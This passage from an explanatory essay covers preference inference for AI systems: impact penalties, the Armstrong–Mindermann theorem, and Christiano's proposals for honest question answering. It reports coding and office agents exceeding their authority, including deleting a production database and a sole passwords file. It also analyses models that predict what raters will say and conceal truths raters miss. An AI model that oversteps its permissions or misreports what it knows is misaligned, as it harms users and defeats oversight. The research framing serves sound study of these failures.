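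The result in the last row has the same cause as the lava problem. If Alice's route never went near it, the vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered histories in which she might have broken the vase, and so avoided it.

The inference also depends on how long the robot thinks Alice has been there. If she has been there longer, an unbroken vase is stronger evidence that she cares about it, but having picked only two apples suggests that she has little interest in apples.

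These were tiny grid worlds designed to show what the method can do, and the robot had an exact model of how they worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of that information with learned models and got simulated robots to reproduce a specific skill from a single state. Some preferences will still leave no such trace. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did nothing to put it there, so the method wouldn't infer that they want it.

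### When leaving things alone is wrong

A penalty for change needs no theory of Alice, and it protected the vase she never went near. It works as a rough prior that the world is already how people want it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, review methods of the form

reward = stated reward − λ × (distance from a baseline)

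The baseline is usually what would have happened if the system had done nothing. On a Bayesian reading, the penalty encodes the prior, and λ controls how far the stated reward can move the system away from it.

Doing nothing is a safe baseline for a cleaning robot but a disastrous one for a system driving a car on a motorway. It can also make a robot undo its own work. Suppose a robot is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Without the robot the vase would have broken, so the penalty counts an intact vase as a change. The robot can collect its reward for lifting the vase off and then avoid the penalty by putting it back. Measuring each step against doing nothing from that moment on removes this incentive. But a robot that has opened the front door to go shopping then has no reason to close it, even if the wind will knock over a vase indoors. People want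 the robot to close the door and to leave the vase off the belt, and neither baseline gives it a reason to do both.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The system prefers a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that produces a lot of oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because a large value shuts the plant down and a small one permits the toxic reaction. The same penalty discourages unexpected benefits, such as a free way to capture carbon dioxide. To fix this, someone has to tell the system which changes are bad, and the penalty was supposed to make that unnecessary.

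### Short plans and short goals

An undated forum post, *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?*, argues that a bias towards simplicity could protect people who leave things out of their instructions. In its example, a user some years from now says "tell me a story" to Siri. Siri could copy a story from the internet, or kidnap a great author and force them to write one. The post predicts that Siri will copy, because neural networks favour simple functions and the instructions for copying are much shorter.

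The post admits that this is hard to make precise, because the instruction "tell me a story" is equally short whichever action it leads to. A commenter objects that a second agent that does the job may be simple to build, even if its later actions are complicated. The reply is that a short description of such an agent is itself a short program for the task. That is correct, but it weakens the argument, because "build an agent that gets stories" is then a short plan that might end in a kidnapping.

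The post is about the length of the plan, but the trouble with the vase comes from the length of the goal. "Get a story" is a short goal, and it rules out neither copying nor kidnapping. A system can combine a short goal with a very long plan, which is what mainly worries Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes ends in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software by acting at random probably won't even produce a change that the engineers accept. Limiting the system's abilities by the right amount can make it useful as well as safe.

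A preference for short plans therefore helps when harm takes effort, as kidnapping does, but not when the harmful plan is the short one. Walking through the vase is shorter than walking around it, and "delete everything in this folder" is shorter than a list of the files to delete. Powerful tools make this more common, because a single command can do a lot. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the production database and all backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours.

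A preference for short goals helps prevent a different mistake, in which the assistant assumes wishes that the user doesn't have. In one test from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a user asks an office agent to respond to a client's email complaint. Four of eleven models replied and then commented on a linked internal ticket. The shortest goal, to reply to the email, was the right one because the user had left nothing out.

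### Agents that do more than they were asked

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were junk, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, called ".env.old", looked like junk but held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted it.

The researchers also ran 76 scenarios in two versions, one of which included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch. The agent Claude Code exceeded its authority in 0 to 4 per cent of runs with that paragraph and 16 to 21 per cent without it, depending on the underlying model. It could evidently respect a stated boundary, but often guessed wrong when the prompt left the boundary out. The researchers had picked these scenarios by hand, and in a larger, more varied set the paragraph reduced one model's rate by 2.6 percentage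 points, compared with 17.1 in the original set.

The software around the model mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 per cent of runs in Claude Code, with its permission checks switched off, and 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. The model's prior about what users want was presumably much the same in both, so the gap shows how much a check before acting can make up for a bad guess. The rates may be somewhat too high, because human reviewers found that about a quarter of the flagged runs in a sample of 50 were false alarms.

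Other tests find the same behaviour, though their rates aren't comparable. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5 per cent of file-management tasks. *SNARE* (2026) reports overstepping in 19.5 per cent of 10,000 runs, but its method steers testing towards the scenarios that trigger overstepping most often.

In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, eleven models working with email, calendars and support tickets made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs. They also did so in 12.8 per cent of the runs that met the user's goal, so checking only whether the task got done would miss most of these errors. The models did worst on ambiguous requests, such as one to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there were two. Their instructions told them to ask which one the user meant, but on requests like this they acted without asking 38.8 per cent of the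 time. When the request was clear, only 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

What counts as authorised is partly a matter of opinion. Three people reviewed 106 of the possible changes and reached no clear majority on 28 of them. On the other 78, the majority view matched the benchmark 92 per cent of the time.

When three of the models were told to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named, they made 52 to 71 per cent fewer unauthorised changes. The share of tasks they completed also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. That drop probably overstates the loss to users, because nobody answered the agents' questions, so a task counted as a failure even when it needed only a "yes" that would take a user a few seconds.

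The seconds users spend answering these questions add up, and the questions protect them less as they become more frequent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve every action stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A question about the only copy of the passwords is worth an interruption because nobody can restore the file. But if the agent also asks about every temporary file, the user may click "approve" on the password question without reading it carefully.

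## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

An assistant that infers goals from behaviour has to know something about how people act on their goals. Designers gave CLIPS the assumption that a player usually takes the easier route, and gave the robot that spared Alice's vase the assumption that she had acted more or less sensibly. But people also make consistent mistakes, such as giving in to temptation or misjudging risks. A designer who can't list them all might hope the assistant will learn both the goals and the mistakes by watching people for long enough.

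Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make. They also argue that a simplicity prior doesn't help, because some of the shortest explanations of a person's behaviour are badly wrong about what the person wants.

They describe a person in two parts. The *reward* R gives each action in each situation a score from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it. The *planner* p turns the reward into behaviour, and contains all the person's skills, biases and errors. The result is a *policy* π, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation. A planner and a reward fit the person if

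p(R) = π

The observer sees only the person's policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows all of π, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so watching the person for longer can't help.

### Why Nora eats cake

Suppose Nora has a snack every afternoon. When she orders it in the morning, she picks fruit salad. When she chooses at the counter, she picks chocolate cake. At least three explanations fit:

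| Planner | Reward | What an assistant with this reward would order |
|---|---|---|
| Always does what she wants most | Fruit if ordered ahead, cake if chosen at the counter | Whatever Nora would have chosen |
| Gives in to temptation at the counter | Fruit is better | Fruit every time |
| Worries too much about her health in the morning | Cake is better | Cake every time |

Most people would probably guess that Nora wants fruit and gives in to temptation, and Nora might well agree. An economist who treats choices as revealing preferences would say that she always does what she wants most. These explanations predict the same snack on every occasion, so watching her snack for another year would not help us choose between them.

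### Any goal fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward. Nora's snacks are therefore compatible even with her hating all food, if her planner turns every goal into the same snacks.

Bayes' rule runs into the same problem. The likelihood of a policy under a given reward is a sum over planners:

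P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Without a prior over planners, P(p), this likelihood is undefined, so the observer can't update on what Nora does. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

Other kinds of ambiguity in rewards are less serious. Doubling every score, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change which option is best. If the same actions are best under two rewards in one setting, an observer can distinguish the rewards by watching a rational person in other settings, but more settings don't necessarily help when the person's rationality is unknown.

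An assistant's *regret* is how far its choices fall short of the best possible total, measured by the person's true reward. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Everitt and colleagues proved this in 2017 for systems that receive a corrupted reward signal.

The half comes from comparing a reward with its negative. Take any reward R, with a best possible total B and a worst possible total W, and suppose the assistant earns T. If R is the true reward, its regret is B − T. If the true reward is −R, the best possible total is −W and the assistant earns −T, so its regret is T − W. The two regrets add up to B − W, so at least one of them must be half of that or more. Applying this to the reward with the widest gap between best and worst gives the bound. For example, if either cake scores 1 and fruit −1, or the other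 way round, an assistant that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, which is half the maximum of 2 and the lowest it can guarantee.

In the reviews NIPS published with the paper (2018), one reviewer thought that this no-free-lunch theorem for preferences added little to Everitt's, and that the important contribution was the part on simplicity. That seems fair, since it isn't very surprising that an observer can't learn anything without making assumptions, and the usual remedy is to prefer simple hypotheses.

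### Three explanations that are too short

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of its shortest program. They then construct three *degenerate pairs*, which reproduce the behaviour exactly but don't capture what the person wants:

| Planner | Reward | What an assistant with this reward would order |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: ignores the reward and returns π | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
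| Greedy: picks the action with the highest score now | 1 for whatever Nora does, 0 for anything else | Whatever Nora would have chosen |
| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest score now | −1 for whatever Nora does, 0 for anything else | Whatever Nora would not have chosen |

The indifferent planner returns π by definition. The greedy planner picks the action that scores 1, which is always the one π prescribes. The anti-greedy planner picks the action that scores −1, which is again the one π prescribes.

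These pairs are short because each consists of the behaviour plus a few lines of code. Suppose the shortest program for everything Nora would ever do takes 1,000,000 bits. The indifferent pair needs those bits plus a line or two that makes the planner ignore its input, so it might take 1,000,100. No pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward produces the behaviour. If a pair took only 900,000 bits, adding the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward" would give a program for Nora's behaviour well under the supposed minimum of 1,000,000 bits, which is a contradiction. The lengths of the degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the length of the shortest pair.

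A similar construction reverses any explanation. For a planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If "Nora wants fruit but is weak at the counter" fits, so does "Nora wants to avoid fruit but acts against that wish except when she is weak at the counter". In a Python program, the change may amount to replacing `max` with `min`, which is equally long, and reversing the sign of the scores. An assistant that chose the reversed planner and reward would work as hard as it could against what Nora wants.

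Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the indifferent planner runs as fast as the behaviour itself, and they sketch a proof that the greedy pairs can be almost as fast if the planner can read the reward's code. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has one part that is trivially short. Requiring the two parts to be about equally long would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

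### What is proved and what is argued

None of this yet shows that a simplicity prior would choose a degenerate pair. Being almost as short as the shortest pair isn't enough, because under that prior a pair 100 bits longer than the shortest is less probable by a factor of 2^100. The degenerate pairs are more probable than the pair people would recognise as right only if they are shorter, which Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove.

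| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward fits some planner | Proved |
| No policy can guarantee less than half the maximum regret | Proved, by Everitt and colleagues |
| The degenerate pairs are nearly as short as any pair that fits | Proved for languages that can express the constructions briefly; argued that reasonable languages can |
| A reversed pair is about as short as the original | Proved and argued in the same way |
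| The pair that people would recognise as right is longer than the degenerate pairs | Conjectured, with informal arguments |

They give three arguments for the conjecture. First, human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account of the planner would have to state how strong this effect is for wine, for chocolate and for each individual. Second, people disagree about what counts as a mistake, depending on their culture, personality and even the order of the questions, so any verdict seems to contain information that isn't in the behaviour. Third, although philosophers and economists have long studied rationality, nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences.

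The reviewer who credited Everitt with the theorem had called an earlier version of this step a strong, unjustified assumption. They found the authors' response convincing and raised the paper's score, but the step is still a conjecture in the paper.

### The Occam sufficiency hypothesis

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the constructions but disputed the conjecture. He suggested that the shortest program for Nora's behaviour might consist of a description of what she really wants and a description of how she really plans, with the planner applied to the reward. He called this the *Occam sufficiency hypothesis*. If it is true, the million-bit program for her behaviour already consists of the intended planner and reward. The indifferent pair must include that program to return π, so it contains the intended pair plus an extra line, and Occam's razor would favour the intended pair.

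Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs are consistent with this, and Kokotajlo argued that their three informal arguments don't count against it either. The intended pair may be extremely complicated, but that matters only if something shorter generates the same behaviour. It may contain information that the behaviour doesn't, but so does every other way of generating the behaviour, including the shortest. And long searches have also failed in physics, where most people still trust simplicity.

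He argued that physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann combine a planner with a reward. The history of the universe has degenerate explanations too. The law could be a complete list of events, with empty initial conditions, or the initial conditions could be the complete list, with a law that does nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest explanation. If such explanations showed that we can't use simplicity to find people's preferences, they would also show that we can't use it to find the laws of nature.

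Kokotajlo didn't claim the hypothesis was true. He suspected that a mature science of the brain would describe many interacting parts, and that people would then have to argue about which parts an assistant should respect and which it should correct. But he offered one case in which simplicity does seem to reveal what someone wants. Suppose a person professes to care about the poor but gives little, and only when others are watching. Wanting to look caring explains this behavior without the string of special excuses that caring about the poor would require. Many people would draw the cynical conclusion because it is the simpler explanation.

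Armstrong agreed that the degenerate pairs had much stronger formal support than the conjecture did. He thought the intended pair looked simple to us mainly because people have a built-in theory of other minds, which is very hard to write as code. He said that ruling out the three degenerate pairs by hand would take only a couple of bits, but others almost as bad would take their place, and anyone who excluded them all would have specified the right pair themselves.

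He defends the conjecture mainly by comparing two compressed files. One unpacks into a picture, and the other unpacks into the same picture plus a second, detailed one. The second file has to be larger unless the second picture follows easily from the first. Here the first picture is Nora's behaviour, and the second is a map of her biases, which records how far each choice falls short of what she wants. The intended pair generates both, while the degenerate pairs generate the behaviour and a trivial map with the same value everywhere.

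Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the conclusion. If his hypothesis is true, the second picture does follow from the first, because the most compressed version of Nora's behaviour already contains her planner and her reward. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but said that the failure to find a simple way to derive the biases from the behaviour was evidence that none exists. That evidence seems weak and leaves the conjecture open, because a derivation can be short to state and still be infeasible to carry out. For example, "Try every planner and reward pair in order of length until one reproduces the behaviour" is a short instruction that nobody could ever finish following.

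Armstrong's argument is stronger for the reversed pair. Kokotajlo objected that one can add a double negation to any theory, yet Occam's razor still works elsewhere. But a doubly negated law of physics makes the same predictions as the original, so it hardly matters which one a physicist picks, whereas it matters a great deal whether Nora wants fruit or wants to avoid it. Even if the sufficiency hypothesis is true, the intended pair is shorter than its reverse only by the length of a sign change, and a slightly different programming language could make the reverse shorter.

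### Prediction and counterfactuals

Several people who commented on the exchange said the difference depends on what the explanation is for. A degenerate pair works just as well for predicting Nora's snacks or imitating her. But an assistant meant to help her do better than she does on her own has to use the reward by itself, and a degenerate pair gets the reward wrong.

Kokotajlo answered that physicists also need the right division between laws and initial conditions, because they too ask what would have happened if things had been different. He gave the example of asking whether any missiles would have flown if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet. Under the law "the following events happen", changing the initial conditions changes nothing, which would imply that posting the codes would have been harmless.

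This is a good reply, but two of the comments partly answer it. One commenter doubted that simplicity alone would answer such questions correctly even in physics. If it did, the commenter argued, that would be because nature really does run on laws that stay the same when the starting conditions change, whereas it would be astonishing if people really had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise. Another pointed out that physicists see the same law turn many different inputs into outputs, while we see a person's planner applied to only one reward, which we never observe.

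Prediction is also harder for a real assistant than the theorem assumes, because nobody knows what Nora would do in every possible situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies an observer who is unsure how an agent represents the world. Several models of the world can fit the agent's behaviour so far but imply different actions once conditions change, so the observer may be able to say only which actions are possible.

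### Can Nora just tell us?

An obvious solution is to ask people. One commenter suggested that statements like "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now" are evidence about the speaker's own planner, and that this evidence would rule out the degenerate pairs.

But speech is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it. If Nora says that she wants to eat less cake, her statement is one more entry in π. The indifferent planner produces it along with the rest of her behaviour. A rational planner also produces it if Nora enjoys both eating cake and sounding disciplined. If she insists that she really means it, that adds another entry of the same kind.

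To use her words as evidence, an assistant has to assume something about how people's words relate to what they want. If it assumes that people state their real preference nine times out of ten, her remark favours "wants less cake" by 9 to 1. If it instead assumes that people say such things to be polite, whether or not they are true, the ratio is 1 to 1 and the remark is not evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption a *normative assumption*, because it concerns which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't supply it.

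For most instructions this is not much of an obstacle. When someone laying the table asks for forks, the assistant can safely assume they want forks. The kitchen robot made a similar assumption when it took "red" as a truthful answer about the sauce. Defining the intended goal to include what a person would confirm if asked also relies on this kind of assumption. The theorem matters more when words and actions conflict, as Nora's do, because the assistant then has to decide which to treat as the mistake.

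Looking inside a person's head wouldn't remove the need for assumptions either. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob is betting as if he has it. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps her reward is the exact opposite, because she wants to flatter Bob by losing, and she has concluded from his manner that he has the better hand.

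If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we might find that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, which would suggest that she wants money. If she instead estimated it from Bob's behaviour and called when it was below half, that would suggest that she wants Bob to win. But these inferences hold only if the variable we label "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and we would have to assign that label ourselves because her neurons don't come with one.

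### Which assumptions, and how wrong can they be?

People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of these would let a machine infer the rest from data. The usual choice of assumption is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often. Researchers have also modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards.

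All such models are wrong to some degree. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out how much error the models can tolerate. If an observer assumes perfect rationality and the person departs from it in any way, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward will correctly identify the best actions. The Boltzmann model leads to a reward that does so as long as, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other. Nora doesn't meet this condition if she really wants fruit, because she always chooses the cake at the counter.

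None of the standard models is robust to a wrong *discount factor*, which sets how much less a reward is worth for each day of delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cake gives Nora 1 unit of pleasure now and fruit gives her a health benefit ten days later, which she values at 2.5 units. If she discounts by 10 per cent a day, the benefit is worth about 0.87 units today, so she takes the cake. An observer who assumes that she discounts by 1 per cent a day will wrongly conclude that she values the benefit at less than 1.11 units. Even knowing her true rate wouldn't tell the observer whether her impatience is part of what she wants or one of her mistakes.

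The error needn't be as large as in this example. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if there is even a slight error in the assumed discount factor or in the observer's model of how actions lead to outcomes, the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to be even moderately close to the true one.

A model of people as noisy reward-seekers can fit their behaviour well and still be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen can be explained as noisy reward-seeking. The method will therefore always return a reward, but if people don't choose that way, that reward may not reflect what they want.

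Economists have faced a version of this problem for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's choices alone don't determine their rewards, beliefs and discount factor all at once. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and take the discount factor as known. Sometimes they can take the reward as known instead. A player who is serving presumably wants to win the game, so economists can score a win as 1 and a loss as 0, then infer the player's beliefs from their choices.

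Assuming that people improve with experience is of limited help in working out what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well and whose average regret shrinks towards zero. In general, someone observing this person can work out only their favourite action in each situation. If Nora tries everything on the menu and settles on carrot cake, we learn her favourite but not what she would want if it ran out.

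The theorem also has a close relative for ratings, which developers use to train language models. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models how often people choose answer A over answer B:

log-odds of choosing A = attention × (value of A − value of B) + default

The default is a leaning unrelated to the answers' value, such as a habit of picking whichever comes first. Suppose people choose A 73 per cent of the time, which is log-odds of about 1. If they pay full attention, A may be better by 1 with no default, or B may be better by 2 with a default of 3 in favour of A. Whatever the answers' values, some default would produce the same 73 per cent, so more ratings of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations.

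*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving less weight to ratings where bias is likely, by lowering the Boltzmann model's β for them. This limits the damage, but someone has to identify where bias is likely, and a smaller positive β can weaken a misleading preference for A but can't turn it into evidence for B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that training on human feedback can produce useful behaviour even though it only partly identifies the reward.

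An assistant can learn more by changing a person's situation than by only watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in an environment with rescaled rewards, and uses interventions to tell them apart. For example, an assistant could vary the feedback Nora gets to see whether she learns more from praise than from criticism. This approach is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because the paper considers only certain kinds of bias. With no limits on the planner, some planner would fit her responses to the interventions too.

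Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that no rule for choosing among the rewards that fit a person's behaviour can remove the ambiguity. If two people want importantly different things but behave identically, the rule gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about one of them. This rules out a guarantee for every possible person, but a better prior over rewards can still help with most people. If nearly everyone who behaves like Nora wants fruit, a prior that favours fruit will be right nearly every time. Their 2022 paper makes the related point that a learner can have a high probability of success if most true rewards belong to a known set and it searches that set first.

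Such a prior has to come from cases where someone knows what people wanted. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. They don't specify a planner, and the behaviour can be clumsy, biased or just a gesture. The method came close to the best possible score on an existing benchmark of biased behaviour, and it also worked on simulated robot tasks with very poor demonstrations. The training examples show the same planner applied to many different rewards, which the commenter on Kokotajlo's argument said was missing.

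The method still needs someone to know the rewards in the training examples, and the new behaviour has to come from the same distribution as the old. An experimenter could pay Nora £5 each time she leaves the counter with fruit and record how often she takes the cake anyway. To use the result, an assistant would have to assume that she wanted the £5, and that she gives in to temptation in the same way when nobody is paying her.

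## Answering truthfully or predicting what the rater will say

Questions of fact look easier to train on than questions about what Nora wants, because people can often check the answers. But someone still has to write each answer down, and a model trained on those answers could learn to predict what people write instead of what is true.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano set out this problem in 2021. Suppose developers train a model to watch a few days of video and answer questions about what will happen next, such as "Will Alice take the train home tonight?" Human raters supply the training answers. The developers want the *truthful reading* of the task, in which the model works out what will happen and translates it into English. Under the *rater-predicting reading*, the model works out what will happen, including what a rater will write, and gives the rater's predicted answer as its own.

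Suppose someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow and hide it so well that no rater finds out. A capable model may predict the blackmail under either reading. If a user asks whether Alice is in trouble, the truthful reading produces "yes" and the rater-predicting one produces "no". If the raters got every training question right, both readings fit the training data perfectly, and only the prior can distinguish them.

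When raters make mistakes that the model could have predicted, the likelihood favours predicting the rater over answering truthfully. If the truthful reading allows for one wrong label in a thousand, each such mistake lowers its log-likelihood by about 10 bits relative to a reading that predicts the mistake. If a rater overlooks a chair hidden behind a table, and the model has no information about the chair either, the rater's wrong count of the chairs favours neither reading. Christiano suggested asking raters to compare pairs of answers, and training only on comparisons where they are confident that one answer is better.

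### A gap of 9,000 bits

Even with perfect labels, a simplicity prior may favour the wrong reading. In Christiano's illustration, both readings need the same *world model*, an internal description of what is going on, which takes N bits, say a trillion. The truthful reading takes another 10,000 bits and the rater-predicting reading another 1,000. The trillion bits cancel, so the odds in favour of predicting the rater are

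2^(10,000 − 1,000) = 2^9,000 to 1

or about 10^2,709 to 1. The odds are this steep even though the two programs differ in length by less than one part in a hundred million.

The truthful reading is longer because it needs rules for putting the world model into words, including what counts as a train, a home or a threat. The rater-predicting reading doesn't need these rules because the world model already contains people who speak English. It only has to find where a rater's answer appears in the world model and copy it. Choosing another programming language probably wouldn't help much, because 9,000 bits is far more than the hundreds of bits by which Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ.

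### Counting English once

A model that follows the truthful reading describes English twice, once in its translation rules and once in its model of people. Christiano proposed a prior that would count the description of English only once.

The model has two outputs, called *heads*, attached to one world model. One head gives the truthful answer and the other predicts the rater's answer. The prior generates such a model in two stages. It first draws both heads and the half of the world model that excludes how people answer questions. It then draws the other half, which includes the people, and checks whether the heads agree on the training questions. If they disagree, it redraws the second half until they agree.

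Discarding the failures saves bits. Suppose the second stage chooses among 1,024 equally probable descriptions of people, which takes 10 bits. If the heads agree for only four of these, the choice is really among four, which takes 2 bits, so the check has saved 8. In general,

bits saved = −log₂ P(the heads agree, given the first stage)

The heads agree only if the people in the world model use English correctly. Christiano supposed that randomly drawn people would do so with probability 2^(−10,000), the same as randomly drawn translation rules. The check then saves 10,000 bits:

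| Model | World model | Heads | Saved by the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the rater | N | 1,000 | 0 | N + 1,000 |
| Truthful, usual accounting | N | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Both heads, usual accounting | N | 11,000 | 0 | N + 11,000 |
| Both heads, Christiano's accounting | N | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |

A model with two rater-predicting heads saves nothing, because its heads agree whatever the people are like. A commenter on *Understanding the two-head strategy for teaching ML* (2022) compared this to a door with no lock, which almost anyone can push open, whereas you learn a lot about a key if it opens a complicated lock.

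The size of the saving depends on Christiano's assumption about randomly drawn people. If they spoke correct English with probability 2^(−4,000), the check would save 4,000 bits and the truthful reading would still lose by 6,000 bits. Nobody could run the procedure as described because it would need about 2^10,000 draws. Christiano hoped that ordinary training could approximate it by alternately adjusting the two halves.

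At best, this produces a tie. To break it, Christiano would add training questions that an ordinary rater gets wrong but a more careful process gets right, perhaps using extra cameras, several people and help from AI. A model that predicts the ordinary rater would then no longer fit the data, so it would have to predict the careful process instead. If that takes 2,000 bits, its total is N + 2,000. The truthful model's total can stay at N + 1,000, because the check for agreement uses only questions that the ordinary rater got right. Christiano described the assumptions behind these figures as somewhat heroic.

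### Savings for the wrong reading

Hubinger (2021) analysed the proposal with Christiano in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* and found several ways it could fail. The most general is that a model that predicts the rater can also save bits by imposing a check, which can be on something other than English.

For example, the model could require its world model to be logically consistent. Suppose this requirement takes 100 bits to state and saves 50,000 (both numbers are invented). The rater-predicting model's total then falls to N − 48,900. If the truthful model adds the same requirement and saves 60,000 bits from both checks together, the two models are still tied. But consistency may already rule out many of the people who misuse English. If the two savings overlap by 3,000 bits, the truthful model's total is 3,000 bits higher than the rater-predicting model's.

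Another check is a bigger problem for the original proposal. It would require that one half of each training input be predictable from the other half. Very few world models would pass, and those that passed would already describe the world in detail, probably including how people use English. Checking the English would then save almost nothing, so the truthful reading would keep its full disadvantage.

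The obvious repair is to run the checks on all possible inputs, so that the checks contain no information about the training data. But the two heads *should* disagree about situations that would fool a person, so the check has to skip questions that the people in the world model couldn't be expected to understand. A world model can then pass easily if the people in it understand nothing. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem. Such people wouldn't fit the training labels, but because world models containing them pass the check, passing is no longer rare and no longer saves many bits. Hubinger suggests applying the check only to basic facts about the world, if someone can find a way to identify those facts without a model of a person.

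Some of the other problems might be easier to fix. Dividing the world model between two stages may itself require extra bits, although a network that can grow as needed might avoid most of that increase. The second stage could also save bits by drawing people who never get into situations that are hard to describe. If nobody ever lives for a million years, for example, the model doesn't need to describe what such a person would say.

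### Penalties for length and running time

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each plan, and people approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. A plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that the camera will show the picture, the system has to represent the theft somewhere in its world model. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

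The reporter could be a *direct translator*, which puts the contents of the world model into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the video. These correspond to the truthful and rater-predicting readings. Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would produce the direct translator however the system reasons. They reject a method if they find one plausible counterexample, so their results show that a method could fail, not that it usually would.

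They assume that the human simulator has to contain its own model of a person, instead of borrowing one from the world model. Under this assumption, a penalty on complexity seems more likely to favour the translator, because a translator needs only definitions of human concepts, while a simulator also needs to know how a person reasons with them.

Their counterexample is a system with a very large world model. The simulator's length depends on how people think, so it stays about the same as the world model grows, but the translator may have to define "diamond" in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields. They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. People in this world see only how many cells are on in each large block, and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move. The translator has to list the cells that make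 up each object. Suppose the simulator takes 50,000 bits and the translator takes one bit per cell. Once the objects' patterns contain more than 50,000 cells in total, the translator is longer and the penalty favours the simulator.

A penalty on running time is another option. The best-known prior of this kind is the *speed prior*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a variant that gives each program p that produces the data the weight

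2^(−length of p) / running time of p

Doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A program that is 20 bits longer than another therefore has the same weight if it runs about a million times faster. Unlike Solomonoff's prior, this one is computable, though calculating it is far too slow for practical use.

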